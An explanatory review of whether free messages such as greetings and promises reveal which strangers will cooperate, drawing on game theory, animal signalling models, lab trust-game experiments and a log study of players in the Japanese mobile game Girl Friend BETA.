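# Whether free messages between strangers reveal who will cooperate: evidence from online games and experiments

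## What it would mean for a free message to be reliable

Players of online games often have to rely on strangers. In Girl Friend BETA, a Japanese mobile game that Takano, Wada and Fukuda (2016) studied in *Lightweight Interactions for Reciprocal Cooperation in a Social Network Game*, players belong to groups of up to 50 and do better when members help one another. Suppose a stranger joins such a group and sends everyone a greeting. Some players will spend their own resources helping the group, while others will take help and give none. The members would like to know which kind of player the newcomer is, but so far they have only the greeting to judge by.

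Cooperation here means giving something up to benefit another player. A player's cooperativeness is their tendency to cooperate, which researchers estimate from how often they do so. A defector benefits from others' cooperation but does not cooperate. A signal is anything a player does that others can observe and draw conclusions from. Some signals take considerable money or effort to send. In economists' standard example, an able worker completes a long course of education that a less able worker would not find worthwhile. A greeting, by contrast, is cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". The sender gives up nothing and takes on no obligation, and the receiver cannot check the message when it arrives.

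*Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), distinguishes free messages about what the sender is like from those about what the sender plans to do. A promise is a statement that the sender will cooperate, which nothing in the rules enforces, so it can turn out to be false. A greeting such as "Hello, everyone" makes no claim that could be false, so anything the group learns from it must come from what sort of player tends to send one.

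### Who gains by lying

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) used this version at the University of Amsterdam. Your own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
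| **You cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **You defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Two players each start with 4 and can talk before choosing whether to cooperate, which costs a player 4 and gives the other 8. If you plan to defect, the other player's cooperation raises your payoff from 4 to 12. If you plan to cooperate, it raises your payoff from 0 to 8. The gain is 8 in both cases, so either player has as much reason to say "I will cooperate" and hope to be believed when planning to defect as when planning to cooperate.

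Farrell and Rabin conclude that talk cannot get two selfish players to cooperate in the dilemma. They contrast this with two friends choosing a restaurant. If one says where she is going, she wants the other to believe her only if it is true, and once he believes her, she has good reason to go there. A selfish player who promises to cooperate wants to be believed whatever she intends, and she still earns more by defecting once she is believed. But Farrell and Rabin add in a footnote that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does, and not otherwise. Such people may have reason to keep a promise that the other player believes.

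In a trust game, one player risks money on a second player, who can then share the gain or keep it, so only the second player is tempted to exploit the other. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had player A choose whether to stay out or go in, and player B choose whether to cooperate by rolling a die on A's behalf.

| What the players choose | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
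| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
| A goes in, B defects | $0 | $14 |
| A goes in, B cooperates | $12 with a chance of 5 in 6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

B wants A to come in whether B plans to cooperate or defect. B gains $5 from it by cooperating and $9 by defecting, so here a B who plans to defect has the stronger motive to sound trustworthy. A has nothing comparable to lie about. The die can also hide B's defection, because an A who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether B defected or rolled and was unlucky.

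In the standard trust game, as *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?* describes it, players can cooperate to different degrees. A starts with a sum E and gives B any part of it, S. The experimenters triple S, and B returns any amount R, which leaves A with E − S + R and B with 3S − R. A vague message such as "I'll be fair" is harder to classify as kept or broken in this version than in the all-or-nothing game, which is one reason to use the all-or-nothing game to study promises.

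### Reliability as a matter of proportions

These payoffs give the motive for lying, but what the group may infer from a greeting depends on who in fact sends greetings. A reliable signal, in the sense used from here on, is a message that cooperators send more often than defectors do, so that a person who receives it rightly changes his or her estimate of what the sender will do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

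P(cooperator | greeting) = P(greeting | cooperator) × P(cooperator) ÷ P(greeting)

Suppose that 50 of 100 strangers are cooperators and the other 50 are defectors, and that 80% of the cooperators and 40% of the defectors send a greeting. Then 40 cooperators and 20 defectors greet, so a stranger who greets has a 67% chance of being a cooperator, up from 50% before the greeting. Silence is also informative, because only 10 of the 40 silent strangers, or 25%, are cooperators.

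Whether a 67% chance of cooperation is enough depends on the payoffs. In the trust game above, A gets $10 on average from a cooperator and nothing from a defector. If a stranger is equally likely to cooperate or defect, going in earns A $5 on average, the same as staying out. After a greeting, the average rises to about $6.67, so an A who cares only about average earnings should go in. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7. In that version, the same A should stay out even after an equally reliable greeting, because $6.67 is less than $7.

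The starting proportion of cooperators also matters. If only 10 of the 100 strangers are cooperators, then 8 cooperators and 36 defectors greet, so a stranger who greets is a cooperator 18% of the time. That is nearly double the original 10%, so the greeting is still a reliable signal by the definition, even though more than four in five of the people who send it are defectors.

In the 50–50 case, the defectors who greet benefit from it, and nothing stops the 30 silent ones from copying them. If defectors learn to greet as often as cooperators do, 40 of each will greet, and the chance that a greeter cooperates returns to 50%. Greetings are then worthless as evidence, even though the cooperators behave as before. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT that, more generally, messages carry no information in equilibrium if the sender always wants the same response from the receiver.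 In equilibrium, each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's. Models of honest signalling are attempts to find something that would stop the share of defectors who greet rising from 40% to 80%.

Among real players, defectors do not always promise as often as cooperators do. Charness and Dufwenberg let 91 B players write to A before A chose, and sorted what they wrote into promises and everything else. Of the 48 who promised, 38 cooperated, compared with 14 of the other 43. The rates needed for Bayes' rule are the shares of cooperators and defectors who had promised, which were 73% and 26%. A promise raised the estimated chance that B would cooperate from 57% to 79%, and the lack of one lowered it to 33%.

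Those figures pool two versions of the game that had rather different results. When staying out paid $5, 75% of promisers cooperated, but so did 56% of those who made no promise, so a promise was fairly weak evidence of cooperation. When staying out paid $7, the rates were 83% and 16%. The difference between the versions may not mean much, because each produced only 24 promises, and Charness and Dufwenberg say some messages were borderline between a promise and empty talk.

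### Four claims that are easy to run together

The statement that messages "work" between strangers can mean several things, and they call for different kinds of study.

| Claim | What can test it |
|---|---|
| People who send messages cooperate more than people who do not | Records of who sent messages and who cooperated |
| Sending a message makes the sender cooperate more | An experiment in which chance decides who may send, or what they may say |
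| Receiving a message makes the receiver cooperate more | An experiment in which chance decides who receives one |
| Receivers can tell honest messages from false ones | Receivers' predictions about senders whose actual choices the researchers know |

Reliability requires only that senders cooperate more. It does not matter for the group's inference whether writing the greeting did anything to the stranger.

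The evidence is harder to interpret for anyone who wants to raise cooperation by getting people to talk. When Charness and Dufwenberg let B players write a message, 67% of them cooperated, compared with 44% in sessions without messages (both figures are from the $5 version). The experimenters decided which sessions had messages, so it is unlikely that the B players in one condition were just nicer people. But B players who wrote a message also knew that A would read it, so the higher rate may not come from writing alone.

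Ismayilov (2015), in a chapter of *Essays on promises, trust and disclosure* written with Jan Potters, tested whether promising makes people cooperate or whether cooperators are just more likely to promise. Each B wrote a message, a random draw decided whether A received it, and B learned the result before choosing. Among the B players whose messages never arrived, 15 of the 43 who had promised cooperated, compared with 3 of the 22 who had not. Cooperation did not fall in a control treatment that barred promises, so Ismayilov and Potters attributed this gap to cooperators being more likely to write promises, rather than to promises binding the people who make them. Delivery did seem to matter, since across all messages 33 of 65 B players cooperated when A got the message and 18 of 65 when A did not. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, still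 regarded it as unclear whether promises work through the act of promising or because people use them to signal what they intend.

The effect of receiving a message should be measured separately from the effect of sending one. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports that, in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, sending a message about the task and receiving a cooperative one each raised cooperation, sending by reminding people of norms of fairness and receiving by reminding them of norms of trust. The content of a message can matter more than its arrival. In a game where one player chooses whether to go in, *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* reports that receiving a message did not significantly raise the rate of going in, but receiving one that contained a promise raised it from 35% to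 50%.

Face-to-face conversation mixes all of this, because each person both sends and receives messages. In the Amsterdam prisoner's dilemma studied by He and colleagues, 21% of players cooperated if they chose before meeting their partner, and 77% if they first talked freely for two minutes. Meeting in silence barely raised cooperation. In another treatment, players could talk but could not say anything that either choice might turn into a lie, and 43% cooperated. From the differences between treatments and players' expectations of each other, the researchers attributed about 74% of the increase to people judging whether their partner was cooperative and acting on that judgement, and the remaining 26% to the binding effect of promises.

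A direct way to test whether people judge strangers correctly is to show them someone whose choice is already on record and pay them for guessing it. Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki (2021) did this in *Predicting Trustworthiness Across Cultures*, with 273 participants in France and Japan and 26 strangers who had earlier played Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game as B. Participants were right between 50% and 52% of the time from photographs or silent video. French participants who also heard the sound predicted cooperation for 66% of the strangers who had cooperated and 48% of those who had not.

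The listeners could have done as well as they did just by noticing who had promised, since the strangers who promised were more than twice as likely to cooperate and the listeners rated them as more trustworthy. So even this result doesn't quite show that people can spot a lie. Testing that requires comparing guesses about broken promises with guesses about kept ones. *Promises and Lies* (Chen and Houser, 2016) comes closer to such a test. Its observers read handwritten messages from a trust game and predicted what the writers would do.

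The best-known study of the question in an online game, by Takano and colleagues, analyzed game logs. Players chose when to send messages rather than being randomly assigned to send them or keep quiet. Such logs can show that players who send more messages also cooperate more, which is what a group needs to know to judge a stranger by a greeting. But the logs would look much the same if messages had no effect on anyone and the keenest players happened to be both the most talkative and the most helpful.

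## Theories of how a free signal can stay honest

If a greeting makes a group more willing to help, defectors gain by greeting too. Once they greet as often as cooperators do, the group can't use greetings to tell them apart. Members who realise this start ignoring greetings, and then nobody has a reason to greet or to stay silent.

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a message. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the receiver's belief gives the sender a reason to do what she said. "I will cooperate" fails both tests when two selfish players play the prisoner's dilemma once. A selfish receiver who fully believes the promise still earns more by defecting, so even true information about the partner would be useless to her. Such information does help player A in the trust game, and anyone who likes to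 cooperate with people who cooperate.

Talk can also fail when nobody has a motive to lie. If receivers ignore all messages, senders have no reason to choose one message over another, so the messages carry no information and receivers are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. The serious reason to distrust a greeting is therefore that the sender may have a motive to fake it.

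That objection assumes that all senders want the same response, that players never meet again, that lying is no harder or riskier than telling the truth, and that any two players are equally likely to meet. Each theory of honest signalling drops at least one of these assumptions.

### Signals that cost something

Biologists found the same puzzle in animals. A peahen does best with a mate of high genetic quality, and every peacock would gain by seeming to be one. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that peahens can trust a spectacular tail because it is a burden. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and proved that, under fairly general assumptions, signalling can be stable when the principle's conditions hold.

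Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cooperating to show that you care* that a costly signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones if it is worth sending only for the honest ones. Charging everyone the same fee does not always separate them. In the $5 version of Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, getting A to come in is worth $5 to a B who will cooperate and $9 to a B who will defect. If a message cost $6, only the defectors would find it worth sending.

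Cooperators often have more to gain if the partnership lasts. A costly signal of good intentions can therefore be worth sending for people who plan to stay and collect the benefits, but not for those who plan to defect at once or leave. In Barclay and colleagues' own model, the signal is an act of help, which is worthwhile only for someone who has a stake in the other's welfare and will therefore reciprocate trust. By this reasoning, a newcomer to a group in Girl Friend BETA who spends resources on the other members gives them better evidence of good intentions than one who only types hello.

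The biologist John Maynard Smith asked in the title of a 1994 paper, cited by Takano and colleagues, whether reliable signals must always be costly. His best-known signalling model is named after Sir Philip Sidney, who is said to have given his water bottle to a wounded soldier. In the model, one player knows how badly he needs the water, and the other decides whether to give it to him. In a recording for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith described a case where the two have no conflict of interest, because the soldier benefits from asking exactly when Sidney benefits from giving. When their interests do conflict, complete honesty in this game is stable only if asking has a fairly high cost, according to *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*.

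### Shared interests

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the easy case with a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she is able, she gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an undemanding one, which would bore her. If she is less able, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. The employer also wants the right match, so she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If the less able applicant also got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it paid better, either type of applicant would claim to be able, and the employer would learn nothing.

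Many real cases fall in between. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an applicant of ability *t* wants the employer to think her ability is *t* + *b*, which is slightly higher. If she gives a precise figure, she inflates it, the employer discounts it, and she inflates it further, so the figure isn't credible. But a vague claim can be credible. If the employer distinguishes only "strong" from "weak", a weak applicant who calls herself strong may end up in a job she cannot do. The larger *b* is, the vaguer a claim has to be for the employer to have reason to believe it.

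Cooperation between strangers may be one of these mixed cases. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter should go for the stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that her partner will, so she has good reason to want a message. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a partner who plans to hunt rabbits also gains by promising to hunt stag, since she gets 8 instead of 7 if the promise is believed. The promise is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game, whereas Farrell and Rabin suspect that it helps a good deal.

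If shared interests keep free messages honest, those messages should be most informative when players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, and less informative as the temptation to exploit grows.

### Honesty that is free and lies that are not

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals can be free even when interests conflict. In their simplest example, an animal of quality *q* can send a signal *s* of any strength. Signals up to *s* = *q* are free, and any signal above *q* kills the sender, so every animal signals its true quality. A milder penalty also works, and an honest sender's loss can be as close to zero as one likes, provided the penalty rises steeply enough for signals just above the sender's true quality.

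Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general version of this result. Suppose a sender asks for an amount *z* of some resource and would get a benefit B(*z*) from it. Let *ẑ* be the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the sender's quality *q*. The signal itself also changes the sender's fitness, by an amount T. Számadó and colleagues looked for every T that would make the sender ask for exactly *ẑ*, and found that it has the form

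T(*q*, *z*) = D(*q*) − B′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½B″(*ẑ*) + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

Adding this to the benefit B(*z*) gives the sender's total, which near *ẑ* is

B(*ẑ*) + D(*q*) − ε(*z* − *ẑ*)²

If ε is positive, this total is highest when *z* = *ẑ*, so a sender who exaggerates loses more than it gains. D(*q*) is what an honest sender loses by signalling. It doesn't depend on what the sender asks for, so it doesn't affect that choice and can be positive, zero or negative. Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle and study the trade-off that a liar faces.

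Among people, that trade-off might come from a lying cost, the discomfort a person feels at saying something false or breaking a promise, apart from any material penalty. In the $5 trust game, if A believes promises, B gets $10 by promising and cooperating, $14 minus the lying cost by promising and defecting, and $5 if A stays out. People whose lying cost exceeds $4 will keep the promise, and the others will break it.

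But both kinds of people do better by promising than by staying silent. If everyone promises, a promise does not help A tell them apart, even though promising has made more people cooperate. A promise can also help A tell them apart only if some would-be defectors dislike lying enough to stay silent but still prefer defecting to making a promise and keeping it. Payoffs and a dislike of lying are not enough to produce such people in this game, although nearly half of Charness and Dufwenberg's B players made no promise.

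Lying costs also do little to explain why a greeting would reveal who will cooperate, because a defector who writes "Hello, everyone" has told no lie. The theory therefore predicts that promises will be more reliable than pleasantries.

### Punishment

Other people can keep a free signal honest by punishing liars. Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock's tail with the black throat bib of the male sparrow, a standard if somewhat contested example. A bib takes almost no energy to grow, and birds with "dominant" bibs win more of their contests. A weak bird could in principle grow one, but other sparrows can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack cheats. A peahen can't test a peacock this way, because his genetic quality shows up only later, in the offspring.

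People similarly punish exaggeration more than understatement. If a dealer says that a car does 30 miles to the gallon and it does 20, the buyer may sue or tell everyone. If the dealer had said 10, the buyer would hardly complain. This is roughly the pattern of penalties that lets honest signals stay free.

Mistakes undermine this arrangement because receivers sometimes punish honest senders. In the trust game, a fine of just over $4 for defecting would make B cooperate if A could see B's choice, and honest players would never pay it. But A sees only how much money A receives, which is nothing one time in six even when B cooperates. If A fines B whenever A receives nothing, the fine has to exceed $4.80 to deter defection, and an honest B loses about 80 cents on average.

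Lachmann and colleagues expect people to turn to costly signals when they meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when the gain from deceit exceeds the likely punishment. A greeting to a group in Girl Friend BETA only partly fits these conditions. The game shows members what others in their group do, so they can soon see whether a newcomer helps. But the greeting makes no claim they could check, so they could punish only a failure to help, and a newcomer who leaves quickly may escape punishment.

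A theory that relies on punishment must also explain why anyone punishes. A sparrow that attacks a cheat risks injury, and all the other sparrows benefit. Lachmann and colleagues left open why natural selection would preserve such behaviour. Some biologists cite this gap as one reason not to count signals kept honest by punishment as costly signals, a dispute that is partly about labels. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that the gap is a poor reason to exclude them.

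### Meeting again

The simplest punishment is to stop cooperating with someone who has cheated, which hurts only if the two would have met again. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each partner 2 a round, and that exploiting a cooperative partner pays 3 once and then nothing, because the partner gives no more help. Let *w* be the chance of another round. A player who stays honest can expect

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *w*)

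and a player who exploits can expect 3. Honesty pays if 2 ÷ (1 − *w*) is at least 3, so the chance of another round must be at least 1/3.

This changes if the exploiter can find a new victim every round. Such a player earns 3 each round while an honest one earns 2, so lying earns more at any value of *w* unless moving to a new victim reduces the liar's payoff. Suppose each move reduces it by *m*. The liar is 1 ahead after the first round, which requires no move, and gains a further 1 − *m* in each later one. Honesty therefore earns more on average only if *m* is greater than 1 ÷ *w*, which is about 1.1 when the chance of another round is 90% and 2 when it is 50%.

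Groups can make lying unprofitable by making newcomers wait. If a group gives newcomers nothing in their first round, a liar who moves on after each victim earns 3 every second round. That averages 1.5 per round, less than the 2 an honest member earns. Honest newcomers also lose a round, but only once. Gossip has a similar effect if a liar's bad reputation reaches the next group before the liar does. In Girl Friend BETA, players can leave a group at any time and apply to another. The main obstacle Takano and colleagues describe is that the new group's administrator has to accept them.

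Repeated meetings give people a reason to be honest, but they do not automatically make a greeting informative. A player who plans to quit tomorrow has as much reason to say hello as one who plans to stay for a year. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that compete month after month. Each would like the other to believe its offer to restrict output, even if it does not intend to follow through.

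They note, however, that the offer becomes self-signalling if a cheat ends up sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. In the example above, suppose the group makes an exploiter lose 1 in every later round. The exploiter's total is then 3 − *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is negative once *w* is above 3/4. A would-be exploiter should then prefer not to be trusted at all, provided that he or she can't easily escape the losses by leaving.

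*Honesty through repeated interactions* (2016) uses the Sir Philip Sidney game to show that repeated meetings can also sustain honesty by creating a cost of deception, even when the signal has no observable cost and the receiver cannot directly observe deception. The theory predicts that free messages will be more trustworthy among people who expect to keep dealing with each other, and less so where leaving is easy.

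### Private signals and their mimics

Cooperators might instead try to recognise one another. In a population of defectors, a few players could start to send an unfamiliar message and cooperate only with others who send it. Because they defect against everyone else, they lose nothing, and they gain whenever they meet each other, so their numbers grow. A similar idea in biology is the "green beard", a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, the ability to recognise it, and a tendency to help others who have it.

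Defectors can copy the message. With the payoffs used above, a sender who meets one of these cooperators earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Mimics therefore do better than the cooperators they copy, and they spread until the message no longer predicts cooperation.

In *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals*, Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2018) modelled a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and strategies spread if they earn more than average. Players could cooperate always, never, only with senders of their own message, or only with senders of a different one. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao proved that if each message has some unconditional defectors sending it at the start, the share of every kind of cooperator falls to zero, however many messages there are.

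*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates 1,800 players who could choose among 100 signals. Small random changes kept altering which signals they sent and how they responded. A signal spread while it drew cooperation from others. Its success then attracted exploiters, players stopped responding to it, and a different signal replaced it. Defection remained more common than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation never died out.

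Most of those signals carried a small cost, so they were not strictly cheap talk. But the cost did not keep them honest, and a signal's frequency depended more on the net benefit it currently brought its senders. If something similar happens among people, particular phrases should be reliable for a while and then become less reliable, and a new phrase should be more informative than an old one.

### Neighbours who stay put

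The proof by Ramazi and colleagues depends on players meeting at random. In a network, cooperators can meet each other more often than they would by chance, a pattern called assortment. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, compared random meetings with networks in a model where players first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent, then play a prisoner's dilemma. They included only four of the eight possible strategies. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, added the other four.

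In the codes below, the first letter shows whether the player announces an intention to cooperate (A) or does not (N). The second shows whether the player cooperates (C) or defects (D) with a partner who announced this intention, and the third shows the same for a partner who stayed silent.

| Code | Strategy | Signals? | If the partner signals | If the partner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Unconditional cooperation | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
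| ACD | Conditional cooperation | Yes | Cooperates | Defects |
| ADC | Paradoxical cooperation | Yes | Defects | Cooperates |
| ADD | Strategic defection | Yes | Defects | Defects |
| NCC | Silent cooperation | No | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| NCD | Conditional defection | No | Cooperates | Defects |
| NDC | Suspicious cooperation | No | Defects | Cooperates |
| NDD | Unconditional defection | No | Defects | Defects |

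Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1 + *r* and the cooperator gets −*r*. Here *r* is the cost of helping divided by the difference between its benefit and its cost, so a higher *r* means a harder dilemma. Signals are free, but every strategy except ACC and NDD loses γ, a "reasoning cost" for the effort of responding to signals or of saying one thing and doing another.

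When everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors dominated unless differences in earnings had little influence on whom players copied. However, cooperation was common on a grid of 40,000 players who each played with four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more, as long as *r* was no higher than about 0.3 and the reasoning cost was below about 0.25. With only the original four strategies, cooperation on the grid fell once *r* passed 0.15.

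The strategies on the grid replaced one another in a cycle. With *r* at 0.02 and γ at 0.06, conditional cooperators spread into areas of unconditional defectors, because they cooperate with each other and refuse to help players who stay silent. Unconditional cooperators then replaced them, since they do equally well among signallers and lose no payoff to reasoning. Suspicious cooperators exploited the unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors exploited the suspicious cooperators, after which the cycle repeated.

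False signals harmed cooperation most in the harder dilemma, with *r* at 0.2. At a reasoning cost of 0.1, strategic defectors spread among the conditional cooperators who believed them. Unconditional defectors, who had no reasoning cost because they didn't pretend, then replaced the strategic defectors, and cooperation stayed low throughout. At 0.18, the reasoning cost was too high for pretending to survive, and cooperation recovered. Above about 0.25, cooperation collapsed because the reasoning cost was also too high for conditional cooperators to keep responding to signals.

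This explanation is partly circular, because the model penalises deceit from the start. A defector who sends a false signal loses γ and one who stays silent does not, although conditional cooperators lose γ too. The dilemmas are also mild. Even at *r* = 0.2, the recipient of help gains six times what the helper gives up, and at 0.02 the recipient gains 51 times what the helper gives up. Players on the grid cannot move, so a liar soon runs out of trusting neighbours, whereas a player of Girl Friend BETA can look elsewhere for people who will trust them.

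The need for a network seems fairly robust within this family of models. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) let players sometimes switch to a random strategy instead of copying a neighbour. On three kinds of network, cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random, apparently because random switches broke up stable clusters of defectors. Without a network, random switching barely raised cooperation. The models therefore predict that free signals will be more reliable in small, stable circles of contacts than among strangers who keep changing partners.

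### Messages as social grooming

Takano and colleagues explain their findings in Girl Friend BETA differently, by comparing messages to grooming. Apes build and maintain relationships by cleaning one another's fur, which takes the groomer a lot of time and benefits the partner's hygiene. Human groups are larger than ape groups, so people would not have time to maintain all their relationships this way. On this view, people use forms of grooming that take less time, such as eye contact and gossip, and the messages in the game are another.

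This may well describe what the messages are for, but it does not explain why a defector would not send them. Takano and colleagues say that ape grooming works as a reliable signal because it takes so much time. An ape that spends an hour on one partner cannot spend the same hour on another, while a player in the game can greet up to 49 others with a single message. Quick messages solve the problem of grooming a large group, but they lack the time commitment that made grooming reliable. Takano and colleagues infer that humans must have evolved some mechanism that makes low-effort signals reliable, but they do not say what it is.

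The same gap appears in work on the origins of language. Beecher's *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* argues that language can develop only where interests barely conflict. A published commentary objects that people's interests often conflict, yet they communicate as if they did not. It proposes a "Platform of Trust", a social setting in which communication is normally honest and takes little effort. The proposal doesn't explain what keeps communication honest in that setting, which would still require one of the mechanisms above, such as repeated meetings or punishment.

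Greetings might also be informative without any safeguard against liars. A keen player may greet people and help them simply because she enjoys the game. Biologists call such a by-product a cue, and Barclay and colleagues suggest that signals can begin as cues that observers happen to find useful. A cue can stay reliable as long as it brings its sender little or no benefit, because defectors then have no reason to copy it. If greetings began to attract a lot of help, defectors should start sending them too, which would make greetings less reliable.

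## Messages and cooperation in a Japanese mobile game

Takano and colleagues compared the messages players sent in Girl Friend BETA with the help those players gave. Their data come from one competition within the game, and they counted only one kind of help.

CyberAgent, a Tokyo company, released the game in October 2012. Players collect cards and build decks from them. They play mainly to get more powerful cards, which they get by drawing lots or by ranking high in a special event. The event in the study ran from 25 March to 8 April 2013. Players searched for large enemies and attacked them to earn "event points", and those with the most points received the best prizes.

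An attack earns points in proportion to the damage it does. A player with full energy can attack four times, and must then wait for the energy to return or use an item that costs 100 yen. If an enemy is too strong for one player, that player can ask the group for help. Members who help earn 1.5 times the usual points, and players who take turns attacking within ten minutes of each other do extra damage. But a player can fight only one enemy at a time, and anyone who joins a fight has to stay until someone defeats the enemy or it leaves after an hour or two.

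Takano and colleagues studied groups with at least five active players, out of a maximum of 50, and counted only messages and help between members of the same group. A member could send a direct message to one player, send a group message to all members, or post on the group's forum. A companion paper, *Reciprocal Altruism-based Cooperation in a Social Network Game* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2015), adds that messages were limited to 30 Japanese characters and that any player could read them on the receiver's profile page.

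Messages were free to send, and the only reward for sending them was a few lottery points for players who did so at the start of the day. Entering the lottery took 200 points, and the card players could win did not make them any stronger. The messages therefore come close to pure cheap talk, although a player who collected every small reward had a slight reason to send one each day.

### Finishing off a weakened enemy

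When several members have nearly beaten an enemy, whoever strikes the last blow frees the others to look for new enemies. But that member earns few points, because the enemy has too little strength left for the blow to do much damage. Each member would therefore rather someone else used up an attack on it. Takano and colleagues counted striking this last blow as cooperation. The table shows the payoffs for two players, with your own payoff first.

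| | The other attacks | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You attack** | Cannot happen | S, T |
| **You wait** | T, S | P, P |

The best outcome for you is T, when the other player finishes the enemy. The next best is S, when you do it yourself, and the worst is P, when you both wait and waste time. The players cannot both attack, because the first blow ends the fight.

Takano and colleagues compare this to the Leader game, in which T > S > R > P and S + T > 2R, where R is what each player gets if both cooperate. A pair does best when exactly one of them cooperates, so two people who play repeatedly can do well by taking turns, which gives each an average of (S + T) ÷ 2. *Analysis of Altruistic Behavior on Social Games* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2013), an earlier report by the same researchers, compared a situation in a social game to the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind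 a snowdrift and each hopes the other will shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the Snowdrift game, unlike the Leader game, cooperating together is better than cooperating alone. This difference doesn't matter here because players cannot finish off the same enemy together.

This is a milder dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma, because if you are sure that the other player will wait, you do better to attack. The motive for lying is different too. Within a single fight, a false promise to cooperate would backfire, because if a player who plans to wait promises to finish the enemy, a partner who believes the promise will also wait, and both will end up with P.

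A player might still want to seem cooperative to get help in later fights. In their study of pairs, Takano and colleagues called a relationship reciprocal if each player had cooperated with the other at least once. In a sample of 5,000 players who had spent money on the game, each additional reciprocal relationship was associated with about 16% more event points, after adjusting for the player's level and spending.

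To find the last blows in the logs, Takano and colleagues divided the points from each attack by that player's median and counted the attack as cooperative if the result was 0.40 or less. For example, if a player's median is 1,000 points, an attack that earns 400 or fewer counts as cooperative. The researchers call a player a cooperator if at least 10% of the player's attacks are cooperative, but their regressions use the number of cooperative attacks.

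The measure leaves out most of the ways players can help, including answering calls and keeping a chain of attacks going, because the researchers could not track everything. It also treats strong and weak players differently. If an enemy can take only 300 points' worth of damage, a player who usually earns 1,000 points scores 0.30 for finishing it, which counts as cooperation. A player who usually earns 400 scores 0.75 for the same act, which does not count. Someone who usually attacks in long chains could also get a low score by attacking alone once.

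A player can also strike the last blow without sacrificing much. Takano and colleagues point out that attack energy is full again the next morning, so a player about to go to sleep loses little by using what is left on a weakened enemy. For that player, S is larger than T. If people also tend to say good night before they log off, messages and "cooperation" would occur together for that reason alone.

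### What went with sending more messages

Takano and colleagues fitted two regressions, each to 80,880 randomly sampled relationships between players. One predicts how many cooperative acts a player received from the group, and the other predicts how many the player gave. They counted messages and cooperation over 48 hours, starting at a random time for established members and at the time of joining for newcomers. They estimated the links separately for the two kinds of player, and most were stronger for newcomers.

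Players who attack often will strike more weakened enemies whether or not they are generous, so the regression for cooperation given adjusts for the number of attacks the player made multiplied by the number of help requests the player received from the group. The regression for cooperation received adjusts for the number of attacks the other members made multiplied by the number of requests the player sent them. Both also adjust for the day of the event. Some players had far more cooperative acts than a simple model of random counts would predict, so the researchers used a version that allows for this extra variation.

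The results for established members are easiest to read as rate ratios. A rate ratio is the factor by which the expected count changes when a predictor rises by one, so a ratio of 1.13 means 13% more cooperation for each additional message.

| One more of these by an established member | Cooperation given | Cooperation received |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 1.01 | 1.0005 |
| Group message | 1.13 | 1.05 |
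| Forum post | 1.05 | No detectable effect |
| Cooperative act | Not in the model | 1.11 |

How much senders cooperated is evidence about whether their messages are reliable signals. All three kinds of message were associated with more cooperation by the sender, and all three associations are far too strong to be due to chance in a random sample of this size. If an established member was expected to finish off two enemies in 48 hours, a similar member who sent one more group message would be expected to finish off about 2.25.

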